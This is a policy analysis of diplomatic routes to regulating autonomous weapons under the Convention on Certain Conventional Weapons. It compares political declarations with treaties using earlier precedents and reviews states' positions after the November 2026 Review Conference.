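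Article 8, which covers review and amendment of the convention, allows any party to propose an additional protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the convention's depositary, must then ask all parties whether to hold a conference on the proposal. If a majority agrees, and it includes at least 18 parties, the Secretary-General must promptly convene the conference and invite all states. States outside the CCW can participate fully in negotiating the protocol.

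A single objection therefore cannot block the conference. A majority of the 128 parties is 65. Ireland told the preparatory committee that most parties had already called for progress towards negotiations, either in Brazil's statement for 47 states or in Algeria's for the African parties. A request under Article 8 would succeed if all of them supported it. But some may want to negotiate only if Russia and the United States take part, and would hesitate to call a conference by majority.

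Adopting a protocol at such a conference would be harder than convening it. Article 8 requires participants to adopt additional protocols in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single objector could probably block a protocol. The article does not mention political declarations. A conference could issue one alongside a protocol, or in place of a protocol that failed, but it would have to rely on its own rules of procedure.

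Palestine treated Article 8 as a fallback if the Review Conference refused a negotiating mandate. Panama wanted to explore it for a similar reason and doubted that another GGE repeating the same discussions would be worth the money. If the old mandate continued, Panama wanted no more than five days of meetings.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Breadth | Likely strength of the text | Exposure to a single objection |
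|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all CCW parties | Slow; the GGE needed three years for its set of elements | All 128 parties, including the main military powers | Limited to what the most reluctant party accepts | High, in the GGE and again when the parties meet |
| Declaration by a group of parties | Fast; the 2025 paper took about two months to grow out of a speech | Only the states named; 42 parties in 2025 | As strong as the group's members will accept | None for publication, but opponents can block discussion or endorsement |
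| Text negotiated outside the CCW | Depends on the organisers; consultations may take years | Open to every state, though military powers may stay away | Potentially strong, but weaker if organisers seek many endorsements | None, unless the organisers choose to require consensus |
| Protocol together with a declaration | Slowest overall, because the protocol needs twenty consents | All parties for the declaration; only consenting states for the protocol | Strongest if states put the main limits in the protocol | High, and one objection can stop both texts if they are linked |

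Governments can start with one route and switch to another later. The mandate agreed in November 2026 lets them propose a declaration in the GGE while the legal nature of the instrument is still undecided. A group could submit a full draft in 2027 and seek consensus on it. If a few parties refused, the group could publish the draft in its members' names in 2028, as the states concerned with anti-vehicle mines did in 2006, and then open it to governments outside the CCW.

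Starting in the GGE would give the sponsoring states advice from military and legal experts whose governments might never endorse the declaration. But the sponsors would have to keep their original draft, because if they accepted every change that Russia or the United States asked for and still failed to get consensus, they would be left with a compromise text that those governments did not support.

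## A first step towards a treaty or a substitute for one

Supporters of a political declaration on human control rely on four premises about what the non-binding form can do:

- States can agree on a declaration sooner than on a treaty.
- A declaration can include military powers that would refuse a treaty.
- A declaration changes how armed forces behave.
- A declaration leads to binding law, or at least does not prevent it.

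Not every supporter needs all four. A government that considers a treaty unattainable can accept a declaration that comes early, includes the main powers and improves their conduct. But one that wants a treaty, as Argentina did when it offered conditional support in 2017, has to believe that the declaration will not make a treaty harder to achieve.

### The argument over the form

A declaration should be quicker than a treaty because it needs no ratification and gives governments less reason to argue over wording. However, the GGE still needed three years for a non-binding set of elements, because delegations disagreed about what the weapons are and how much control people need over them.

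In September 2026, Singapore warned that a treaty without the states most capable in these weapons would hardly be effective. According to the United Nations transcript, it still shared the hope for binding rules and accepted that many governments would consider a treaty the gold standard. South Korea also wanted all the major states involved. Neither country proposed a declaration, but their reasoning favours whatever form the capable states will accept.

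Stop Killer Robots had answered this argument a month earlier in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), which urged states that still value international law to negotiate a treaty even if others refused to join. The campaign wanted them to protect existing norms and civilians, and not to let opponents waste years of work. The Philippines made a related point in September, saying that the subject concerns the whole international community and not mainly the great military powers.

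The disagreement is partly about how a treaty works. If it works only by restricting its members' own weapons, Singapore is right, because a treaty among states without autonomous weapons would restrict very little. But a treaty can also stigmatise a weapon and stop its members from buying or building it later. These effects matter more for a weapon that dozens of countries could assemble from commercial drones than for one that only three can build. Singapore's objection also applies to declarations, since a declaration would be no more effective than a treaty if the capable states ignored it.

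Supporters expect a political declaration to change how armed forces behave. They expect a defence ministry that has endorsed one to revise its manuals, so that officers learn the new rule and commanders plan attacks differently. Other governments can also embarrass a state that breaks its public promise. Sceptics reply that governments endorse what they already do, and that a promise nobody checks will do little to restrain a state once a war is going badly.

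Frank Sauer, a specialist in autonomous weapons, attended the 2018 talks with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for a ban. He told ECFR that year that the Franco-German declaration was a good first step, but that some countries might join "with the aim of making it the last step of the talks". Germany would then have ended up with less than its governing parties had promised.

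His worry is about motives, so no wording can fully remove it. Governments that oppose a treaty could endorse a declaration on human control, then argue at the next meeting that the CCW has dealt with the subject and should turn to implementation. Governments with little interest in the issue may agree. Opponents can already block a protocol by objecting, because the CCW decides by consensus. A declaration would give them a more respectable reason to object, but it is hard to know how much that would matter to them.

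### Explosive weapons in populated areas

The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas is a close precedent, because it concerns how armed forces carry out attacks and governments negotiated it outside the CCW. Eighty-three countries adopted it in Dublin that November (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, *EWIPA Dublin Conference 2022*, 2022). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2025) describes it as the first formal international recognition of what bombing and shelling do to towns. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to restrict or refrain from such attacks, as appropriate, when they may be expected to harm civilians.

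The declaration now has 90 endorsers, according to Explosive Weapons Monitor's *From Commitment to Practice*. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, South Korea and Turkey. Russia, China, India and Israel have not endorsed it.

Some of the military powers that joined the declaration had tried to limit its content. In *EWIPA*, a joint paper on what it should contain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted it to underline that existing IHL is a sufficient framework for protecting civilians in cities, and to avoid implying that every use of explosive weapons there is unlawful. Governments could ask the same of a declaration on human control. Anyone who shares Sauer's worry should be wary of a sentence stating that existing law is sufficient, because opponents of a later treaty could cite it.

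Few endorsers of the explosive weapons declaration have changed their military policy. *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons* (Boillot, 2025) drew on a survey answered by 32 of the then 89 endorsing states. Governments that had done nothing presumably had less reason to answer, so the results probably overstate implementation. Even so, most respondents were still circulating the text, appointing contact points and reviewing their rules.

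Switzerland made the clearest change. It pledged not to use explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas unless it takes sufficient measures to reduce the harm, and its army has updated the regulations for its 81-millimetre mortar to match. Bosnia and Herzegovina restricted heavy munitions in urban areas, and Ecuador issued guidelines on avoiding explosive weapons there. New Zealand added the declaration to the commitments its officials consider when assessing arms exports.

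Most other governments pointed to manuals and procedures they already had. Japan saw no need for further review, and the United States regarded the declaration's content as part of its existing practice.

The Netherlands no longer uses unguided aerial bombs and keeps a database of its weapon deployments, and its defence ministry reports more to parliament. These changes are largely a response to a 2015 Dutch air strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, rather than to the declaration. The strike set off about 18 tonnes of explosives and killed at least 70 civilians. The ministry accepted responsibility only in 2019, after a major media investigation.

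The evidence on endorsing states' conduct is discouraging. The Explosive Weapons Monitor linked the armed forces of five endorsers to civilian harm from explosive weapons in 2024, and those of eight in 2025: Cambodia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. According to the charity Humanity & Inclusion, the number of countries where endorsers' weapons caused harm rose from five to 13. In March 2025, an alleged American strike with Tomahawk missiles, which each carry about 120 kilograms of high explosive, destroyed two houses in the Yemeni city of Saada and reportedly killed at least ten civilians, nine of them children.

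These figures cannot show whether the declaration has had an effect, because nobody knows how many strikes the same armed forces would have carried out without it. States outside the declaration also caused much of the harm. Israeli forces alone accounted for 56% of the civilian deaths that the Monitor recorded in 2025.

Still, a state that has endorsed the declaration can easily reverse its policies. Boillot judges that the United States had the most comprehensive system for assessing and investigating civilian harm after strikes. It rolled back that work after the change of government in January 2025, without having to withdraw from the declaration. The ICRC and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies have since called on states to implement the declaration much faster.

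No binding law has followed the declaration. When some delegations proposed putting explosive weapons on the CCW's agenda in 2026, Russia replied that existing law was sufficient and that neither new norms nor separate expert work was needed. The declaration had evidently not persuaded Russia, which never endorsed it. But the campaign behind the declaration had sought a political text from the beginning, so the lack of a treaty is poor evidence that a declaration can displace one.

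### The Safe Schools Declaration

An army that turns a school into a barracks can make it a lawful target. States that endorse the Safe Schools Declaration, which Norway launched in Oslo in May 2015, undertake to use guidelines against this practice. *Protecting Education in Conflict* (2025) records 121 endorsers by May 2025. It was published by the Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack, which promotes the declaration and monitors its results. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not endorsed the declaration.

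The Safe Schools Declaration has had more visible effect on military rules. GCPEA's *Practical Impact of the Safe Schools Declaration* (2022) lists Ecuador, New Zealand and Switzerland among the states that added explicit protection for schools to their military manuals. New Zealand's manual refers to the guidelines by name. Sudan prohibited military use of schools in a 2017 order to all its divisions. In the Central African Republic, the UN peacekeeping mission copied much of the guidelines into a directive, and in 2020 the government made it a crime to occupy a school.

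GCPEA also counted reports of military use in 13 countries that endorsed the declaration in 2015 or 2016. The total fell from at least 180 incidents in 2015 to about 70 in 2020. In Afghanistan, where the education ministry had asked that security forces leave the schools, the UN verified 42 cases in 2016 and five in 2018.

This is some of the best available evidence that a non-binding text changed conduct in war, but it is not very strong. Reports fell in five of the 13 countries, rose in two, stayed about the same in two, and were too rare in the other four to show a trend. GCPEA did not compare these countries with similar ones that had not endorsed the declaration, so a lull in the fighting could also explain the falls.

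Cases of armies or armed groups occupying schools and universities have since risen worldwide, nearly doubling between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025, according to GCPEA. The African Mirror reports that the coalition counted more than 1,900 in the later period. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the five countries where reports had fallen by 2020, was now among the worst affected. These figures include cases involving armed groups that never made any commitment, so they do not measure how many governments broke their commitments.

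Falling numbers can also mislead. GCPEA's *Education Under Attack 2026* (2026) names seven countries with fewer reported attacks, including Mali, Somalia and Syria, but cautions that the fighting may have changed in some places and that cuts to monitoring may have reduced the number of reports in others.

No treaty on schools has followed, although the declaration has had some influence on law. In 2021 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2601, which refers to the declaration and encourages states to take concrete measures against military use of schools. The Central African law goes further by allowing prosecutors to act. By 2025 GCPEA was calling for "legal codification" of the commitments, so at least the declaration's most active supporters wanted to go beyond it.

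### Cluster munitions

The best precedent for treaty supporters began inside the CCW, at the Third Review Conference in November 2006. The parties could not agree to start negotiations on cluster munitions, as Goose (2006) complained on the final day in *Opening Remarks at Cluster Munition Coalition Press Conference, CCW Third Review Conference*. Twenty-five states presented their own declaration, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Declaration on Cluster Munitions* (2006). They included Germany, Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland, but not the United States, Russia, China, France or the United Kingdom.

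The 25 states called for an agreement that would prohibit the use of cluster munitions among concentrations of civilians, ban types that pose serious humanitarian hazards (for instance because they are unreliable or inaccurate), and ensure that states destroy their stocks of those types. They promised nothing about their own armed forces.

Norway announced the same day that it would hold a conference in Oslo the following February, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. Of the 49 states that came, 46, including France and the United Kingdom, endorsed a second declaration. Poland, Romania and Japan did not approve it, and the United States and Russia stayed away, DefenceTalk reported. The head of the Swiss delegation described the text as "much in the vein" of the November declaration.

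In the Oslo declaration, participants committed to conclude a legally binding instrument on cluster munitions by 2008, according to the record of the negotiations in the Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). They adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, 15 months after the Oslo meeting. It had 112 parties by 2026, according to the draft of the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026).

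The 2006 text does not show that declarations generally lead to treaties. The states behind it already wanted a treaty, and Norway gave them a place to negotiate one where no state had a veto. The anti-vehicle mines declaration from the same Review Conference, which only announced national policies, has not led to a protocol. Whether a treaty follows seems to depend on whether a group has a plan for negotiations, which it can have without first issuing a declaration.

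The cluster munitions treaty is also a fair test of Singapore's argument. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reported continued use by Myanmar, Russia, Syria and Ukraine, none of which had joined. The treaty therefore has not protected civilians from the states most willing to use the weapon. But "hardly effective" would be too harsh a description, because France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had used or produced cluster munitions, took on a legal duty to give them up and destroy their stocks.

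States can also leave a treaty. Lithuania, one of the 25 states behind the 2006 declaration, left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. It was the first withdrawal from any humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Lithuania and four other European states then left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing security concerns related to Russia's war in Ukraine. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) warned that Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention had further eroded the norm against these weapons. However, these governments had to give formal notice and wait for it to take effect, which gave others time to protest.

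### The summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, provide evidence on whether military powers will join a non-binding text. Like the US-led declaration of 2023, they cover military AI in general.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
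| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The details for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), differs on one point, reporting that China also stayed out in 2023. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text on the day. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 states, including France, Pakistan, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

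The United States and China declined to endorse REAIM (2026), although its text was mild. It begins by recognising that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". According to RSIS, it also left out three of the five core recommendations of an expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Dawn attributes some of the reluctance to tension between the United States and its European allies, which made governments hesitant to sign joint texts. If so, a declaration on human control could lose important endorsers for reasons unrelated to weapons. A treaty can also lose states before they ratify it, but those that have joined remain bound when relations worsen, unless they formally withdraw. After both The Hague and Seoul, governments had to decide again whether to endorse a new document.

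The United States, Russia and China have been more willing to accept non-binding texts within the CCW. All three joined the consensus on the Guiding Principles in 2019 and on the set of elements in 2026. They could veto any sentence there, which probably made both texts easier to accept.

### Why compliance rates mislead

The argument is hard to settle by comparing how often states keep binding and non-binding promises, because governments choose the form that suits what they already intend to do. Researchers call this a selection problem.

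A treaty can have a higher compliance rate than a declaration even if its legal form changes no state's behaviour. For example, six states that do not want to build weapons that target people might ratify a treaty banning such weapons, while four undecided states endorse a declaration with the same wording. If all six treaty members have kept their promise ten years later, but two of the four endorsers have fielded such weapons, the compliance rate is 100% for the treaty and 50% for the declaration. That gap may exist only because the treaty's members never wanted the weapons.

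A declaration can also look more effective than it is when the states that endorse it would have complied anyway. San Marino endorsed the declaration on explosive weapons but has no army, so its compliance is not evidence that the declaration works. Denmark appears on GCPEA's list of countries that updated their military manuals, but its manual already called for restraint in using schools when it was published in September 2016, eight months before Denmark endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration. The 2019 English translation added footnotes citing the declaration as a source, so a reader who saw only that version could easily think the endorsement came first.

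Political scientists have argued about the same problem with treaties. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted a binding International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of this effect disappeared once she accounted for the kinds of governments that accept the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar governments and still found an effect. These studies used unusually good economic data, while data on the conduct of war are much worse.

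*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares the two forms more directly. It finds that states agree on ambitious goals more easily in non-binding texts, partly because these can be flexible about who takes part. Such texts can also put pressure on reluctant governments in later treaty negotiations. But binding agreements are usually prepared more thoroughly, which makes changes in behaviour more likely unless negotiators have weakened the targets.

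They also noted that states can build verification and review into a non-binding arrangement, which supports the idea of annual reports under a declaration on human control. It is less clear how far the rest of their argument applies to weapons. Inspectors can measure a factory's discharge, but a munition's software is secret, and a government at war may think its survival depends on using the munition.

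### Which premises the record supports

How quickly states reached agreement has depended more on who was negotiating than on whether the text was a treaty or a declaration. Governments were discussing the text of the declaration on explosive weapons in March 2021, 20 months before they adopted it. The Safe Schools guidelines had a public draft 23 months before the declaration opened for endorsement. The cluster munitions treaty was quicker than either declaration, taking 15 months from the Oslo conference to adoption.

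A declaration does take effect sooner, since the treaty did not enter into force until August 2010. Within the CCW, states also reach agreement faster on a non-binding text than on a treaty if the text's content is modest. The GGE agreed on its first ten Guiding Principles within a year of its first meeting, while the states that proposed treaty negotiations in 2018 were still asking for them eight years later.

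The premise that military powers will join a non-binding declaration more readily than a treaty holds better for the United States than for Russia or China. The United States endorsed the declaration on explosive weapons but did not attend the Oslo conference on cluster munitions. Russia and China endorsed neither the explosive weapons declaration nor the Safe Schools Declaration, and China did not endorse either of the last two REAIM texts. A non-binding form therefore makes it easier for a power to join but does not give it a reason to.

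The evidence that declarations change conduct is weaker. Some governments changed their manuals and orders after endorsing a declaration, most clearly the Safe Schools Declaration, but it is much harder to show that better manuals led to fewer attacks. A declaration on human control might work somewhat better for promises that a ministry can carry out in peacetime, such as requiring operators to pass a test before they may activate a weapon. It would be least reliable for promises that commanders must keep under fire.

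The record shows declarations leading to binding law only where the states issuing them were already demanding a treaty. There is better evidence that a declaration need not prevent a treaty. Demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons continued after the Guiding Principles, the US-led declaration and the Paris declaration, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument.

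Sauer's warning still matters, because none of those texts offered the CCW's parties a choice between a declaration and a treaty. The parties may face that choice in the next two years, since the Review Conference of November 2026 called for an instrument without specifying whether it should be legally binding. A government that wanted to prevent a protocol would then have a strong reason to support a declaration.

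## Where states stand after the 2026 Review Conference

Most governments at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. When the conference closed early on 21 November, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) will recommend whether that instrument should be a treaty or something weaker, such as a political declaration.

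### What governments proposed

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed that a group of experts negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and give a draft to that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his accounts of the drafting are detailed but partisan. The seven states proposed to start from the GGE's set of elements and settle the rest in the negotiations. They did not list any weapons to prohibit.

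Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on LAWS, circulated a compromise on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer kept the goal of a draft protocol but moved the deadline to 2028, with 15 days of negotiations each year.

The United States wanted five years to develop a non-binding instrument, according to *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. That would have allowed work to continue until about the next Review Conference. Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) announced that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots were asking for a protocol within one year.

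| Mandate | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GGE's previous mandate | Formulate elements of an instrument | 10 days a year, 2024 to 2026 | Left open |
| Seven states' proposal | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days in 2027 | Binding |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Binding |
| American proposal | Develop an instrument | Five years | Non-binding |
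| Mandate adopted on 21 November | Elaborate an instrument | 2027 and 2028 | GGE to make a recommendation in 2028 |

### Five days in Geneva

On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The objection blocked the agenda, and the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the talks into informal consultations. Campaigners told AFP that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

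Because of the dispute, the parties never formally reviewed the convention and its protocols, Anews reports, and campaigners and other observers missed many of the discussions. States outside the convention were also shut out. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president in protest, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting.

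*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the argument over the mandate. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. But by Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some wanted the GGE to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and to produce an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol. Another disputed sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

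The supporters of a treaty then gave up one point after another:

- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed to negotiate a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.
- Later drafts proposed an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol".
- The next draft dropped the presumption but kept the mixture of binding and non-binding elements.
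- At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

The loss of the presumption probably mattered more than the change of verb. Under the presumption, the GGE would have worked towards a protocol unless it agreed on something else. Supporters of a protocol now have to win the argument again in 2028.

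Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Thöni confirmed to reporters that some delegations had objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible because the United States opposed a binding outcome but wanted the work in the CCW to continue. By the early hours of Saturday, the draft no longer included the binding outcome.

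### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The new mandate requires the GGE to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside "other possible measures". The GGE must also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports.

The new mandate requires the GGE to write the instrument, whereas the previous one only required it to agree on what an instrument might contain. This is a real advance for supporters of a political declaration, because a finished text could become a declaration with little more than a suitable opening and a decision to adopt it.

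The focus on IHL is close to what the United States requested in September, when it asked the parties to continue by "further elaborating and clarifying how IHL rules apply", according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting. That focus may make it harder to include a promise that machines will not select people as targets. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch support such a promise partly on ethical grounds, and opponents could reply that ethics is outside the mandate. The phrase "other possible measures" leaves some room for the promise. Thöni still expects the GGE to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate.

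The GGE decides by consensus, so Russia could block a recommendation for a protocol and Brazil could block one for a declaration. If the group finishes a text but cannot agree on its legal nature, the text will not be binding, because states will not have adopted it as a protocol. Opponents of a treaty therefore do not need to win the argument about form, while supporters can prevent a non-binding result only by refusing to agree to the text itself. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged supporters to reject any mandate for less than a protocol.

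It is unclear whether the conference endorsed the set of elements, as the GGE had recommended. The reports by Løvold, Anews and the Associated Press describe the new mandate but mention no endorsement. Unless the conference's final report records one, drafters should cite the elements as conclusions that the GGE adopted by consensus.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. She urged governments to start work the following Monday. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to seek rules elsewhere.

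### Positions on the form of an instrument

Governments set out their positions at the conference's preparatory meeting in September. The quotations below come from automated transcripts, and some of the speeches were interpreted. Turkey's quotations are from the GGE's final session a few days earlier.

| State | Its delegation's words in September 2026 | Position on form |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | "finalize work on a protocol" | Binding |
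| Brazil | "a legally binding new protocol to the Convention" | Binding |
| Mexico | "move from deliberation to negotiation" | An instrument with prohibitions; in October it co-sponsored the proposal for a protocol |
| New Zealand | "We continue to favour a legally binding instrument" | Binding, but flexible about how to organise the talks |
| Switzerland | "combining legally binding and politically binding elements" | Prefers a binding instrument but is open to a combination |
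| France | "a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument" | Open to negotiations; supported a protocol in 2024 |
| Germany | "a meaningful instrument" | Named no form |
| China | "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" | Named no form |
| India | "sufficient time for it to continue deliberations" | Named no form; wants further discussion |
| United States | "further elaborating and clarifying how IHL rules apply" | Non-binding, as it proposed before the conference |
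| Russia | "should remain a forum for discussions" | No new restrictions or prohibitions |
| Turkey | "a solid basis for carrying this work forward" | Does not want the work to lead to a treaty |

SIPRI (2025) observed that the public debate can give the false impression that the only choice is whether to negotiate a treaty. The table supports this, since several governments want an instrument but have not said what kind.

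Support for negotiations grew quickly before the conference. Brazil's joint statement had the support of 42 states. A year later, by early September, more than 70 states supported the GGE's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. Its worldwide total of 130 also includes governments that did not speak at the conference or have not joined the CCW.

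**France and Germany.** France and Germany proposed the 2017 declaration but no longer present it as their goal. France (2024) told the United Nations that it supported "the negotiation and adoption of an Additional Protocol", and attached proposals for the protocol's contents that it had drawn up with Germany and five other European states. In September 2026 France said it would help find a mandate that everyone could accept. It also listed unfinished work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

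Antena 3 nevertheless lists France and Germany, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the states that opposed a new binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. This is hard to reconcile with France's written position, and it conflicts with the same article's statement that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. France and Germany may have been willing to accept a weaker text once Russia refused a stronger one. Until either government announces a change, their own statements are better evidence of their positions.

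**Britain, Japan and South Korea** did not commit to a legal form in September. Britain wanted a way forward with broad support, Japan wanted rules that could win consensus, and South Korea insisted on involving all the major states. A political declaration could satisfy all three, provided the United States accepted it.

India asked for a mandate under which states would discuss how they apply the agreed elements and the 11 Guiding Principles at home, and would exchange good practices. It also warned against stigmatising new technologies. The United States similarly proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their obligations under international humanitarian law. Such exchanges are probably the easiest part of a declaration to agree on, and they resemble the transparency measures that France and Germany proposed in 2017. But states can take part in them without committing to keep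 humans in control of decisions to use lethal force.

**China.** China welcomed the GGE's report and supports more rules within the CCW, but it abstained in the UN vote in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Antena 3 lists China and Iran among the states that were open to a protocol in November. China risks little by being open to a protocol while Russia is blocking one, so its position will be clearer if Russia ever stops.

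**The United States.** Since 2024, the United States has moved away from international commitments, even non-binding ones. It led the 2023 declaration on military AI, but in 2026 it did not endorse the REAIM summit's text, and in October it opposed the UN resolution on autonomous weapons. It still takes part in the CCW and asked in September for a multi-year mandate, more sessions and specialised subgroups. If the Pentagon's updated directive on autonomous weapons weakens its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", American diplomats are unlikely to accept a stronger requirement in a declaration negotiated in Geneva.

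During the conference, American delegates said that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had that week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Nobody has announced a joint statement by the two leaders, but one could do more for a declaration than another session of experts.

**Russia and Turkey.** Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control, so a declaration that repeated this would require no concession from it. Turkey praised the elements as a basis for further work, but its reservations at the GGE's last session made clear that it did not see them as a basis for a treaty. It could therefore accept a declaration that stated explicitly that it created no new obligations.

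### The General Assembly votes

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It decides by majority, so opponents cannot block a resolution.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
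| 2024 | Governments should hold informal consultations in 2025 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | The CCW's parties should complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | The CCW should move to negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

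These are committee votes. The full General Assembly votes on the same texts later, and its totals can differ because more or fewer delegations are present. The Assembly adopted the first resolution on 22 December 2023.

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the last two. India, by contrast, opposed the first resolution but was not one of the five states that opposed the 2026 text.

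The resolutions have become more demanding, but support has hardly changed, with 164 votes in favour in 2023 and 163 in 2026. The 2026 vote is more significant because that resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", whereas the 2023 resolution asked for governments' views, which committed nobody to anything. However, the 2026 resolution asked for "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding, so a government that wants only a political declaration could vote for it.

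The votes also do not show that 163 states would move the talks to New York. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* complained that the next resolution merely encouraged "further exchanges" and did not call for another round. Austria and its 30 co-sponsors had written a modest text that supported the GGE's work, which may help explain its wide support.

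### Possible results in 2028

The GGE's mandate ends before the next American president takes office in January 2029, so American policy is unlikely to change much before the mandate ends. The result will depend mainly on how much Russia will accept and how long treaty supporters will wait.

The United States would have to concede little to join a political declaration by all the parties, since it already wants a non-binding instrument. Russia would have to accept an agreed text instead of open-ended discussion, though Løvold reports that it too has shown that it prefers voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama would have to concede more by accepting a declaration as the outcome of two more years of work. In return, they would probably ask for a firm commitment to human decisions or a promise of later treaty negotiations, and Russia would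 probably refuse both. A consensus declaration would therefore probably repeat the September formula of "control and human judgement" and let each government decide what those words require.

A declaration by a group of parties could be stronger because Russia and the United States would not have to agree to it. France and Germany would be natural sponsors, but they would have to return to an approach they have largely set aside in favour of a wider instrument. Austria and Brazil would have to decide that a declaration would not weaken their case for a treaty. They may be more willing to do so in late 2028, if the GGE has failed, than in 2027, when a declaration could give opponents an excuse to stop. Britain, Japan and South Korea might hesitate to join without the United States.

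A protocol would require Russia, the United States and Israel to reverse their positions, Turkey to drop its objection to a treaty, and India to accept negotiations on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026) suggested a conference under Article 8, which would pressure the opponents but probably not remove their veto.

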